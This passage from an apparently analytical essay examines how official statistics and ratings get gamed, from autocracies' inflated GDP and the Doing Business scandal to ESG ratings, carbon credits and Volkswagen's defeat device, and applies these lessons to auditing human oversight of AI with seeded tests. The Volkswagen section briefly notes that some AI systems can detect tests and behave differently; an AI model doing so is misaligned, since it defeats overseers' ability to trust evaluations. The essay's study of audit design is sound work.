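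The 35% counts as exaggeration only if honest autocracies would have the same elasticity as democracies. The best support for this assumption is the pattern of when and where the gap appears. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez 2017), found a larger gap in years of low growth and in the year before an election. Among countries that were initially poor enough to qualify for World Bank grants and cheap loans, the gap appeared only after they became too rich to qualify. The gap appeared in investment and government spending but not in private consumption, exports or imports, which can be partly checked against household surveys or trading partners' records.

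It was also absent in countries that had signed up to the IMF's stricter standard for publishing data. That is weaker evidence, since governments that chose to join may already have been more honest.

Correcting for the gap changes which countries appear to have grown fastest. Among the twenty fastest-growing countries between 1992 and 2008, the number that Freedom House rated "free" rises from four to nine after the correction. China's and Myanmar's economies each grew to more than 3.3 times their original size in the official data, but to a little under 2.5 times in the corrected data. This version estimated that the most autocratic regimes inflated growth by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, which is lower than the later estimate of 35%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

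*Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) gives another reason for caution. It does not discuss autocracies, but it finds that the elasticity between light and GDP varies with the place, period, sensor and size of the area. In the United States, light has been falling while GDP has grown. The satellites observe at about 1:30 or 3 a.m., after most evening activity has ended. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers lit dark wilderness with banks of 1,000-watt lamps, and the satellite detected the light on only half the nights.

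Across American counties, Gibson and colleagues found that GDP growth was associated with growth in the lit area (an elasticity of 0.27) but hardly at all with greater brightness in places already lit (0.03). A country building new suburbs may therefore have a different elasticity from one whose cities are already built, even if both report GDP honestly. They also reanalysed data from the study that popularised night lights, on which the earlier version of Martinez's paper relied. After they excluded the variation explained by year effects, lights accounted for 21% of the changes in GDP within countries, not 77%.

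Martinez tested several of these alternatives and reports that none of urbanisation, access to electricity, the mix of industries or income explains the gap. Differences in lighting would also not easily explain why the gap grows before elections. The evidence that autocracies exaggerate is therefore fairly strong, but the 35% figure could change with better data. The older satellites blurred lights together and could not register differences among the brightest places. *Illuminating the Global South* (Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2025) presents a corrected series for 1992 to 2023, and rerunning the regression on it would be a useful test.

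Even an exact average would not show that a particular government had lied. Martinez thinks China's official growth figures are substantially exaggerated, but he also cites studies that found no evidence of manipulation or concluded that the figures may be too low.

### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

On 1 August 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hours earlier, the bureau had published weak job figures for July and lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump claimed the figures were "rigged" but offered no evidence.

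Revisions to monthly US jobs figures are routine, because some employers answer the survey late. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also checks the survey once a year against unemployment insurance tax records, which cover nearly all employees. In September 2025 the bureau itself published the results of this check, which suggested that the economy had about 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than the survey had indicated. An error this large can arise without falsification, for example when the bureau misjudges how many firms have opened or closed.

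Trump nominated E. J. Antoni to replace McEntarfer but withdrew the nomination at the end of September. Antoni was an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and had criticised the bureau. A government shutdown then kept the bureau from conducting its October household survey, so the United States has no unemployment rate for that month. Because the shutdown caused the gap, it is not evidence that anyone wanted to hide the figure.

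The dismissal and its timing are public record, but Trump's claim about McEntarfer is an allegation. The dismissal does not show that anyone has altered a figure since, though it gives future commissioners a reason to fear publishing bad news. The economist Eswar Prasad, quoted in *The problem with China's unreliable data*, still sees a difference from China, because in the American data "we know what the problems are".

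### Outside traces of human influence

A government could do much to reassure people about AI without falsifying any statistics. Under the usual international definition, a person counts as employed if they do at least one hour of paid work in a week. If AI reduced everyone's working week from 40 hours to 10, the employment rate would not change. If the government also stopped publishing average hours, it would remove the figure that showed the reduction.

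Labour's share of GDP also depends on how statisticians divide self-employed people's income between pay for work and return on capital. Suppose GDP is 1,000, wages are 500 and the self-employed earn 150. If statisticians treat two thirds of the 150 as labour income, labour's share is 60%. If they treat all of it as labour income, the share is 65%. A government could hide a real fall of five points by switching from the first rule to the second.

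Some governments keep public registers of the algorithms their agencies use. A benefits agency where an official signs every award could keep its AI system off such a register if the rules covered only systems that decide without an official. Outsiders could look for omissions by comparing the register with public contracts. A contract for claims software with no matching entry would justify asking questions, although it would not show what the software does.

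For employment, payroll tax could serve the same purpose as value-added tax in the Chinese reconstruction, because an employer who reports a fake job has to pay real tax on it. For the spread of AI, an outsider could look at the electricity that data centres use, or at purchases of computing equipment, which the exporting country also records. Both have a weakness similar to the falling light over American cities. If chips do twice as much work per unit of electricity, AI use can double while electricity use stays level. A government can also rent computing power from data centres abroad, which adds little to domestic electricity use or imports.

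These traces would be better for measuring how much work people and machines do than for showing who decides. Payroll tax could distinguish the benefits agency with forty officials from the one with two, but not forty officials who read every file from forty who sign without reading. Electricity use would not distinguish them either, because the AI system finishes computing before the official sees its recommendation, and so uses the same amount whether she corrects the award or approves it.

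The price and night-light comparisons also depended on reference cases that researchers could trust. Cavallo used four countries where online and official prices agreed, and Martinez used democracies whose GDP figures he considered more reliable. Seeded tests could supply such cases for human influence, but researchers would need an agency's permission to run them, whereas night-light data can be collected by satellite without a country's permission.

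## Gaming of international governance rankings

International organisations and research groups rate countries on matters such as company law and democracy, and investors, voters and aid donors read the results. Governments can influence both the evidence that raters collect inside each country and the people who score it, although they do not control the ratings as they might control figures from their own statistics offices. The best-documented case is Doing Business, a World Bank ranking of countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Like the older statistics, it bears on human influence over AI only by analogy.

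### From a law to a rank

Doing Business covered 133 economies in its first report, in 2003, and 190 in its last, in 2019, according to the World Bank's *More about us* page. *Doing business in a deals world* (Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, 2019) describes how the ranking was made. In each country, between one and four lawyers or accountants estimated how much time and money a standard firm would need to comply with the rules as written. This imaginary firm had 10 to 50 employees and premises in the country's largest city. World Bank staff turned the estimates into scores in areas such as starting a business, getting a construction permit and paying taxes, and combined the scores into a ranking.

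A government can try to raise its rank at every step of this process. It can pass a law and not apply it. It can pressure the lawyers who supply the estimates, which is easier when there are few of them. If four lawyers each estimate that a permit takes 100 days and one then changes her answer to 20, the average drops to 80. The government can also lobby the staff who decide whether a new law earns a point, argue for different weights, or appeal directly to the publisher's managers.

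### What firms experienced

The World Bank also runs Enterprise Surveys, which ask managers of real firms how long procedures such as getting a construction permit took. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett's *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015) compared these surveys with Doing Business on three broadly similar measures and found that the legal times in Doing Business did not summarise firms' experience "even modestly well". The median time for a construction permit was 177 days in Doing Business and 30 days among surveyed firms, according to LIRNEasia's 2015 summary of the same title.

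Times also varied widely among firms in the same country. In India in 2014, following the legal procedure for a construction permit would have taken about 180 days. Firms that obtained one reported an average of 33 days, but some needed one day and others a year. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett conclude that strict rules and weak enforcement create room for "deals", in which how the state treats a firm depends on its connections, bribes or hired fixers. Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett found that the gap between legal and actual times is larger where the rules are stricter.

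The survey has its own weakness, because its Indian average leaves out firms that gave up on getting a permit or built without one. However, *How Business Is Done and the ‘Doing Business’ Indicators*, an earlier paper by Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, found that when a country's Doing Business time fell, the time that firms reported was as likely to rise as to fall. The missing firms would not easily explain this. A minister could therefore improve a country's ranking without saving firms any time.

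Data on what happens in practice can also mislead. Kar and colleagues found that most firms got their permits in under 15 days in both Malaysia, which has a capable state, and Sudan, which they class as a failing one. A quick permit may mean that an efficient office checked the plans or that nobody did. They also found that stricter rules were correlated with less compliance in countries with very weak administrations. They plausibly suggest that officials who cannot carry out a demanding rule start to accept inducements to ignore it.

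### Reforms aimed at the score

India rose from 130th to 100th in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking in a single year. Its government and press celebrated, and the World Bank credited sustained reform. Kar and colleagues report that most of the rise disappeared when Sandefur and Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, applied one consistent method to all the years. Chile fell in the ranking during the presidency of the socialist Michelle Bachelet, after the World Bank added new components such as the time firms spend on taxes.

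Paul Romer, then the World Bank's chief economist, criticised the changes that had affected Chile and resigned in January 2018, twelve days after his first accusations. According to the Center for Global Development's *Data manipulation scandal could topple heads World Bank and IMF explained*, his concerns were well founded and applied to India too. An honest improvement in method can still change the rankings of countries that have done nothing differently, so neither case alone shows that anyone meant to favour a government. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Romer later wrote that events had confirmed his concern that the rankings were easy to manipulate.

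The World Bank also earned money by advising governments on the reforms that its Doing Business ranking measured. Saudi Arabia held large advisory contracts, and after its disappointing result in the 2019 edition, World Bank staff worked to build the ranking more fully into those contracts. Such advice can lead to better laws, but it also gives the publisher a reason to want its clients to rise and shows clients which changes earn points.

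### The changes to the 2018 and 2020 editions

In October 2017, the final draft of *Doing Business 2018* placed China 85th, down from 78th. China had improved, but less than the countries around it. Chinese officials had complained for months that the ranking ignored their reforms, and the World Bank was in sensitive negotiations to raise capital from its members, including China. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), which the World Bank commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale, uses a review of 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former Bank employees to reconstruct what followed.

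A leader of the ranking team sent the report to the printer on 16 October. The next day, aides to the World Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, told the team to calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have raised China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the World Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. The team next considered scoring China on the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of a weighted average, but the same rule would have raised rival countries too.

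A small group then looked for data points that it could defend changing and that would do the "least damage" elsewhere. It changed three, on starting a business, creditors' legal rights and paying taxes. For example, it gave China more credit for a law on secured loans, for which the team had earlier refused full credit. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country had a similar law, so the change affected only China. The three changes raised China's score by nearly one point and moved it up seven places to 78th, the same rank as the year before.

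Each change to China's score might have passed as an ordinary judgement. The bias came from searching only for doubts that could be settled in China's favour. Suppose a country's score includes forty doubtful judgements, each of which could change it by a third of a point. The errors will tend to cancel out if staff settle all forty impartially. But if staff reopen only three that went against the country and reverse them, they add a full point, and an auditor who examines those three may find each one defensible.

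In the draft of Doing Business 2020, Jordan ranked first and Saudi Arabia second on the list of countries that had improved most. Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business who by then directed the department responsible for it, told the team to find a way to remove Jordan from first place. A team member went to Jordan and confirmed that its data were correct. The team then raised Saudi Arabia's score instead, by adding a point for legal rights and reducing the recorded time that firms needed to comply with a new value-added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team had to change its data as well.

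Azerbaijan is a less clear case. Djankov suspected that its government had influenced the private informants who supplied the data, which is a legitimate concern for a publisher. An internal check confirmed most of the country's reforms, but he had the team leave out three of them, so Azerbaijan lost nearly two points and its place on the list. Machen and colleagues concede that some of his orders were plausibly justifiable, because the team's rules on such matters were unwritten. They also found that many employees had feared retaliation if they objected, especially those on short-term contracts, some of whom could have lost the right to stay in the United States.

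### The replies and the closure

Kim told the investigators that his staff might have mistaken his wish to know China's rank for an instruction to improve it. The investigators found no proof that he had ordered any improper change. Georgieva denied bringing Djankov into the work on China and, in a statement published by the IMF (2021), said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. Djankov denied taking part in revising the 2018 edition, although he had approved the changes in an email. He defended his decision on Azerbaijan and said that two regional officials had pushed to change Saudi Arabia's data. Both officials denied suggesting that Jordan should lose first place. Machen and colleagues said they did not mean to imply any misconduct by Chinese or other government officials.

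By 2021 Georgieva headed the International Monetary Fund. Its executive board met eight times on the matter and decided that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role (MercoPress, 2021). The board kept her in office with its full confidence. It was judging the evidence against her and did not dispute that staff had altered China's data, which the World Bank's earlier review had already established.

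The World Bank (2021) discontinued Doing Business on 16 September 2021, the day it released the investigation. Machen and colleagues had recommended less drastic measures, including adopting written procedures, arranging regular outside audits, keeping the rankings within the team until they were final, and giving outside researchers the underlying data.

### How B-READY differs

The successor, Business Ready or B-READY, gives each country three scores from 0 to 100, for its rules, the public services that help firms comply, and what firms experience in practice. The first edition, in 2024, covered 50 economies, and the second, in December 2025, covered 101. For the second edition the World Bank drew on about 58,000 firms and 5,000 experts, according to Rewmi's *Climat Des Affaires*, a Senegalese news report.

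That is an average of about 570 firms per economy, so a government would have to corrupt many informants to change the result. Suppose firms report an average of 60 days for a permit and a government wants the figure to be 45. It would need to persuade only one informant out of four to answer zero, but about 140 out of 570. This protection is weaker if firms fear the government, because they may all adjust their answers in its favor without being asked.

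The World Bank has also tried to discourage competition for rank. ThePrint reported that Norman Loayza, who directs the group that produces B-READY, said "we actually don't even use the word rank in the report". Readers ranked countries anyway, which they can easily do by averaging each country's three scores. Rwanda scored 72.54 for rules, 59.81 for services and 71.47 for practice, and its average of 67.94 made it first in Africa. The Manila Times' *Philippines ranks 53rd in World Bank's 2025 business readiness report* (2026) quotes the head of the Philippine agency for cutting red tape, who welcomed his country's 53rd place out of 101.

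Macedonia2025's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025* reports that the average score for practice was 10% below the score for rules across all 101 economies. This fits the earlier research on deals, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison of two figures measured in days, because the two scores are based on different questions and a point on one may not equal a point on the other.

B-READY has had little time to face the pressures that ended its predecessor, Doing Business. The first edition left out Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The World Bank planned an edition with wider coverage for 2026. *Ease of doing business* (2026), an opinion piece in Mint, expected it in September and argues that the new design closes the loophole that discredited Doing Business. Firm surveys do narrow the gap between law and practice, but they would not stop a senior manager from reopening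 a few doubtful scores. Preventing that requires the kind of procedural safeguards that Machen and colleagues recommended.

### Expert judgement and the decline of democracy

Ratings of democracy depend even more on judgement. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based in Sweden, asks several experts on each country to rate things such as press freedom. Its data show democracy declining around the world over the past decade or so. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) compared this trend with indicators that require less judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits, and found little evidence in them of a global decline in democracy.

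Little and Meng offer two explanations. Experts may have become more pessimistic, perhaps because they read so much about democratic decline, and may now mark down conduct they would once have accepted. Alternatively, leaders may have turned to subtler methods that do not change the countable facts. For example, a president can get a friendly businessman to buy the main television station without jailing a journalist or cancelling an election. They do not rule out a serious decline of this kind, but argue that existing evidence does not establish it.

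Knutsen and colleagues at V-Dem replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that the supposedly objective indicators cover only part of what democracy means, and that choosing and coding them also takes judgement. They disputed that growing pessimism among experts explains the decline in V-Dem's data.

V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are stricter than their colleagues. It works well when one expert changes her standards, because her ratings drift away from everyone else's. If all the experts become stricter by the same amount, their ratings fall together, which looks the same as a real decline. One way to tell the two apart is to have experts rate fictional countries whose descriptions never change. V-Dem already uses such descriptions to compare experts with one another. If ratings of the same fictional country fell over the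 years, the experts would have become stricter.

When counts of events and expert ratings disagree about the state of a democracy, the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. Leaders who know what outsiders count have a reason to avoid those particular acts, so the counts could stay stable either because the democracy is healthy or because leaders are gaming the index. Experts can notice acts that the counts miss, but their standards may shift without their knowing it.

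### Reforms adopted for reputation

Some authoritarian governments adopt highly visible reforms that outsiders associate with democracy. The most studied example is reserving seats in parliament for women. *Gender Quotas and International Reputation* (Bush and Zetterberg, 2021) found in survey experiments in the United States and Sweden that advances in women's representation can make an authoritarian country look more democratic and increase support for giving it aid. *How Autocrats Weaponize Women's Rights* (Bjarnegård and Zetterberg, 2022) calls it "genderwashing" when a regime uses such advances to draw attention away from its repression.

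The experiments show that adopting a quota can benefit a government, but not why any particular government adopted one. A quota also changes who sits in parliament, unlike a law that nobody applies. Rwanda has had a majority of women in its lower house since 2008, and this may matter a great deal to Rwandan women even if the house has little power over the president. The mistake is to treat the quota as evidence of free elections, which it does not measure.

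### Whether rankings change anything

Defenders of rankings can cite substantial evidence that governments respond to them. *Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) studied the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which grades countries' efforts against it. Countries were more likely to criminalise trafficking once the report covered them, and harsh grades added to the pressure. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that Doing Business had also led governments to change their regulations. Some reorganised parts of their bureaucracy to improve their rank, and India ran a campaign across several ministries for years.

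Many of these reforms probably would not have happened without the grades. The trafficking report affects more than reputation, though, since a country with the lowest grade can lose some American aid. Both studies also mainly measure changes in rules, which Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett found to be a poor guide to practice. A law against trafficking lets prosecutors bring cases they could not bring before, but the number of countries with such a law does not measure how many prosecutors use it.

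### A ranking of human control over AI

Suppose an international body ranked countries by how much control people keep over AI. Statutes would be the easiest evidence to collect. If the ranking relied on them, a country whose law required an official to review every automated benefits decision would receive the highest score, whether its agency employed forty officials or two. Local lawyers asked about the law would describe it accurately, but their answers would not show whether the agency had enough staff to carry out the reviews.

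Adding a score for practice would help, but the rankings could then depend on the weights. Suppose country A scores 100 for its law and 20 for practice, while country B scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, A leads by 60 to 55. If practice counts double, B leads by about 57 to 47. Country A would have good reason to lobby for equal weights, and could present this as a neutral choice.

B-READY's remedy of asking many people about their experience would work less well for indicators of human influence. A firm knows how long it waited for a permit, but an official does not know how many faulty recommendations she has missed, and a claimant may not know that an AI system assessed her claim. The ranking body would need to run seeded tests instead.

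Such a ranking could also reward rules that weaken oversight. A government seeking points might require officials to write a justification for every decision. If each justification took five minutes and an official had 200 files a day, the writing would take more than 16 hours, so she would have to paste in standard text. A rule that required written reasons for 20 randomly chosen files would take 100 minutes and leave time to read those files. Raters who scored only the statutes would probably score the rule covering all 200 files higher.

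## Sustainability ratings, carbon offsets and the first AI oversight disclosures

Any ranking of companies by how much control people keep over their AI would have to rely largely on the companies' own claims, because the companies hold most of the records. Private organizations already check corporate claims about sustainability, the carbon saved by forest projects and the exhaust emissions of new cars. These checks are only an analogy for checks on AI oversight, but researchers and courts have had more time to find out how they fail.

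| Claim | Who pays for the check | What the checker sees | How the claim failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company behaves responsibly | Mostly investors | Company reports and other data | Raters measured the same conduct differently |
| A forest project prevented emissions | The project's developer | Forecasts, project documents and forest measurements | The forecasts of deforestation were too high |
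| A car meets American emission limits | The manufacturer, which runs most tests itself | Exhaust during a laboratory test | The car polluted far more on the road |

### Six ratings of the same companies

ESG ratings score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores that six prominent agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. At 0.54, one agency's scores account for about 29% of the variation in another's (0.54²). Credit ratings from different agencies, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default, have a correlation of 0.99.

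To find out why the agencies disagreed, Berg and colleagues sorted all 709 of the agencies' indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices. They then estimated how each agency combined its category scores into a rating. Differences in scope, meaning which matters an agency considers, explained 38% of the disagreement. Differences in weight, meaning how much each matter counts, explained only 6%. The remaining 56% came from differences in measurement. For example, one agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from employees.

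This split depends on the categories. If Berg and colleagues had compared only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap between the agencies and attributed all the disagreement to scope. However, an alternative set of categories and data from 2017 both gave consistent results.

Ratings of human influence could easily diverge in the same way. Suppose one firm rates the benefits agency's oversight by the share of awards that an official signs and gives it a score of 100. Another runs seeded tests, finds that officials catch 14% of planted faults, and gives it 14. Their oversight scores would differ by 86 points even if they agreed on how much oversight should count towards the overall rating.

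Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. A rater who admires a company's published AI principles might similarly give it the benefit of the doubt on staffing.

Disagreement among raters makes it harder to reward good conduct and lets an executive target whichever rating determines her bonus. But it also gives some protection against gaming, because a trick that raises one agency's score may not raise the other five. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardizing ESG ratings partly because they think it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. They also believe the existing scores contain some useful information despite the noise.

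### Having the data and using it

The German asset manager DWS, a subsidiary of Deutsche Bank, labelled €459 billion of its assets "ESG-integrated" in its 2020 annual report. Desiree Fixler, its former head of sustainability, said in Morningstar's *DWS and the Global Crackdown on Greenwashing* that €100 billion to €150 billion was more realistic. DWS had a tool that gave portfolio managers ESG scores for thousands of companies, but she said internal reviews had found very few managers using it.

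DWS rejected her allegations, pointing out that the annual report had defined the label as covering actively managed strategies with ESG data on more than 90% of the portfolio. By that definition, the label could be accurate even if no manager looked at the data. The benefits agency could use the same defence if it counted a claim as "human-reviewed" whenever the official's screen displayed the file.

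DWS dismissed Fixler in March 2021, and she lost her case for wrongful dismissal. American and German authorities nevertheless reached conclusions close to her general complaint. The SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023) reported findings that the firm failed to carry out parts of its ESG policy properly from August 2018 until late 2021. The American subsidiary paid a $19 million penalty over its ESG statements without admitting or denying the findings. Kramer Levin's *Investment Adviser Settles SEC Enforcement Action Concerning Alleged Misstatements* says that one of the subsidiary's leaders had claimed publicly that every investment team used the ESG tool, while some people in senior portfolio management did not know the policy existed.

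In April 2025, Frankfurt prosecutors fined DWS another €25 million after finding that claims such as ESG being "an integral part of our DNA" did not match reality (AFP, *Deutsche Bank asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'*, 2025). DWS accepted the fine and conceded that its marketing had sometimes been "exuberant". These findings do not show whether Fixler's estimate of €100 billion to €150 billion was right.

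*Report DWS Remuneration System*, by the campaign group Greenpeace, alleges that executive bonuses depended partly on the amount of ESG assets, which gave managers a reason to relabel existing funds. If so, the label had become a target for managers as well as a way to sell funds. Greenpeace notes that DWS later removed this goal from its bonus scheme.

### What the EU regulates

*Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) has applied to ESG raters since July 2026. Raters must disclose their methods and manage conflicts of interest, and they may not offer consulting from the legal entity that issues their ratings. A rated company can ask to see the data behind its score and point out factual errors, but it may not influence the method or the result.

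The EU's financial markets supervisor, ESMA, oversees the raters directly. ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers* describes a three-year regime with lighter requirements for small firms. Since 2 November 2026, fund managers and other third parties may publish or distribute a rating only if its provider has applied for the required authorisation, recognition or registration, according to Legal 500's *Horizon Scanner Finance November 2026* (2026). Existing raters that have applied can keep working while ESMA decides, so a rater on the market may not yet have passed a review.

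The regulation leaves the choice of method to the raters, on the grounds that different users want different things. It can therefore expose differences in measurement but does not remove them. A similar law for AI oversight would stop a single legal entity from both advising the benefits agency on its procedures and rating them. It would not stop one rater from giving the agency 100 and another 14, but users could find out why the scores differed.

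### Credits for forest that nobody was going to clear

A carbon credit should represent one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that a project kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Many credits come from REDD+ projects, which aim to reduce deforestation and forest degradation. The developer of such a project forecasts how much forest would disappear without it. This forecast is the baseline, and the project earns credits for the difference between the baseline and the actual loss:

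credits = (forecast loss − observed loss) × tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare

Suppose a developer forecasts that 2,000 hectares of forest would be lost in a year without the project, and satellite images show a loss of 500. If clearing a hectare releases 400 tonnes, the project earns (2,000 − 500) × 400 = 600,000 credits. But if only 500 hectares would have been lost anyway, the project prevented no clearing, and all 600,000 credits come from the error in the forecast. An auditor who checked only the satellite images would not find this error, because the images are accurate.

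The developer of a carbon offset project usually chooses and pays the auditor. The certifier sets the rules and charges fees on the credits it issues. Buyers also have little reason to complain about a worthless credit, because they can still use it in their climate accounts, and they are much less likely to notice the defect than someone who buys faulty steel.

Researchers can test a forecast afterwards by comparing it with deforestation in similar forests without a project. One way is to build a synthetic control, a weighted combination of unprotected areas whose past deforestation matches the project area's. Suppose a mixture of 60% area A and 40% area B matches the project's history, and each area is as large as the project. If A then loses 600 hectares and B loses 350, the estimated loss without the project is 0.6 × 600 + 0.4 × 350 = 500 hectares.

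*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to evaluate 26 projects in South America, Africa and Southeast Asia. Most had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the others had reduced it by much less than they claimed. Eighteen projects had published enough information about their baselines for credits to be compared with results. Their developers had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimated that about 5.4 million of these, or 6%, corresponded to real reductions.

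Verra, which certified these projects, disputed the study. A technical review on its website, *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023), called the conclusions "patently unreliable". It objected that Verra had 93 registered REDD projects, while West and colleagues claimed to analyse only 26 and omitted two of those. A small sample limits what one can conclude about the other projects, but it does not explain why the sampled projects did so much worse than their forecasts.

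A synthetic control can also go wrong if the comparison areas differ from the project area in a way that does not show up in their past. For example, if the government builds a road through a comparison area, the project will look better than it is, and if the road runs through the project area instead, the project will look worse.

In *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) later applied synthetic controls to a larger set of 52 projects in 12 countries. They found that some of the benefits were real but projects still received too many credits.

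In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had received about a fifth of all credits ever issued. For each kind of project, they calculated an offset achievement ratio, the estimated real reduction divided by the reduction that developers had claimed. Overall, less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions.

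| Project type | Credits that represented real reductions |
|---|---|
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Destroying the industrial gas SF6 | 16% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying the industrial gas HFC-23 | 68% |
| Wind power | No statistically significant reduction |
| Improved forest management | No statistically significant reduction |

The last two results do not prove that these projects achieved nothing, because a study can miss a small effect. West and his co-author Andreas Kontoleon also worked on the review by Probst and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent. Tang and colleagues give more independent support, though they used the same general method as West.

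Probst and colleagues blame over-crediting partly on developers' freedom to choose favourable data and assumptions, and partly on adverse selection, in which the projects that gain most from a flawed rule are the most likely to apply. Adverse selection can inflate credits even if every forecast is honest. If forecasts are too high for some forests and too low for others, developers will earn more from the first group and start more projects there. This is a regressional Goodhart effect, like the overestimates among the top-scoring offices.

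Carbon credits can also make the underlying problem worse. Schneider and Kollmuss found in 2015 that Russian factories had increased their production of waste gases to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits by destroying them. An agency that received a bonus for every faulty AI recommendation its officials corrected would have a similar reason to buy a system that made more mistakes.

Verra has since introduced a method for avoided deforestation in which it, rather than the developer, sets each project's baseline. Verra supplies a deforestation forecast for a whole region and divides it among projects according to each area's risk. This removes the developer's most direct way to inflate credits, but regional forecasts can still be wrong.

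Exposing bad credits can also do harm. Julia Jones and Simon Lewis, scientists not involved in West's study, warned that companies afraid of greenwashing accusations might stop paying for forest conservation, according to Mongabay's *REDD+ projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023). Discrediting a measure of human oversight could similarly hurt agencies that had paid for careful review.

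### The baseline for human influence

Human influence also depends on a counterfactual, so an agency could inflate it in the same way that a forest project can inflate its carbon savings. Suppose the agency's AI system makes 1,000 faulty recommendations, officials correct 10, and the other 990 go out as faulty awards. If the agency claims that there would have been 3,000 faulty awards without its officials, it can report that they prevented 2,010 instead of 10, even though its count of 990 faulty awards is accurate.

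The agency's counterfactual is in one respect easier to check than a forest's. The software can save each recommendation before an official opens the file, and that recommendation is usually what the claimant would have received without a review. An auditor can then count the changed awards without a forecast. The count would still include trivial overrides, so the auditor would also have to assess how much each change mattered.

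A log of this kind covers only the last step. If officials had persuaded the agency a year earlier to reject a harsher AI system, they would have influenced every award, but the log would show none of that influence. No one can observe the awards that claimants would have received if voters had elected a different government, either. Larger decisions have fewer comparisons, so estimates of influence over them depend more on assumptions, as estimates for forest carbon offsets do.

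### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States as clean and powerful. To certify a model, a manufacturer had to show that the car's emissions stayed within legal limits during a laboratory test, in which the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the length of the drive. It ran the emission controls fully during the test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

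Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, so the instruments and road conditions were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' high readings.

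The road tests revealed a problem but not its cause. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It admitted that the software existed in September 2015, after American regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, and the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

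An office can behave differently under test without any special software. Suppose an auditor announces five inspection days a year, and the benefits agency brings in extra officials on those days and gives them more time. They catch 80% of planted faults, but officials catch only 10% on the other 245 working days. The audited detection rate is 80%, while the rate for the whole year is (5 × 80 + 245 × 10) / 250 = 11.4%. Unannounced tests with planted files on ordinary days would serve the same purpose as the portable instruments, as long as the agency could not tell the planted files from real ones. Some AI systems can also detect when they are being tested, so the AI as well as the officials may behave differently under test.

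### Where influence differs from emissions

Carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions are physical quantities with agreed units, so two working instruments on the same exhaust pipe should give nearly the same reading, regardless of what Volkswagen claims about its engines. Human influence has no such unit. If an auditor's result differs from the agency's, the auditor may have found a false claim, or the two may only be defining influence differently.

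The ESG ratings offer some evidence that this matters. The six agencies agreed least about governance, with an average correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.53 for environmental matters. Governance is probably closer to human influence, since it concerns how people make decisions in a company. But the environmental correlation is not high either. Environmental ratings combine physical quantities with judgements about policies and risks, and agencies can account for a tonne of carbon dioxide in many ways.

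The detection rate in a seeded test depends partly on which faults the auditor plants. Suppose officials catch 80% of obvious faults, such as a missing signature, and 20% of subtle ones, such as a misread medical report. If 90% of the planted faults are obvious, the detection rate is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74%. If only 10% are obvious, the same officials catch 26%. Auditors could compare offices by planting the same faults in each, but they would need to agree on which faults represent the ones that actually occur.

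Three pieces of advice do not depend on a physical unit: separating the checker from the party that profits, testing under ordinary conditions, and finding out whether people use the information they have. Estimating influence from a comparison group transfers less well. Researchers can find another forest with a similar history, but two government agencies that handle similar claims may differ in their laws, staff and software, and there are far fewer agencies than forests to choose from.

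### New York's hiring audits

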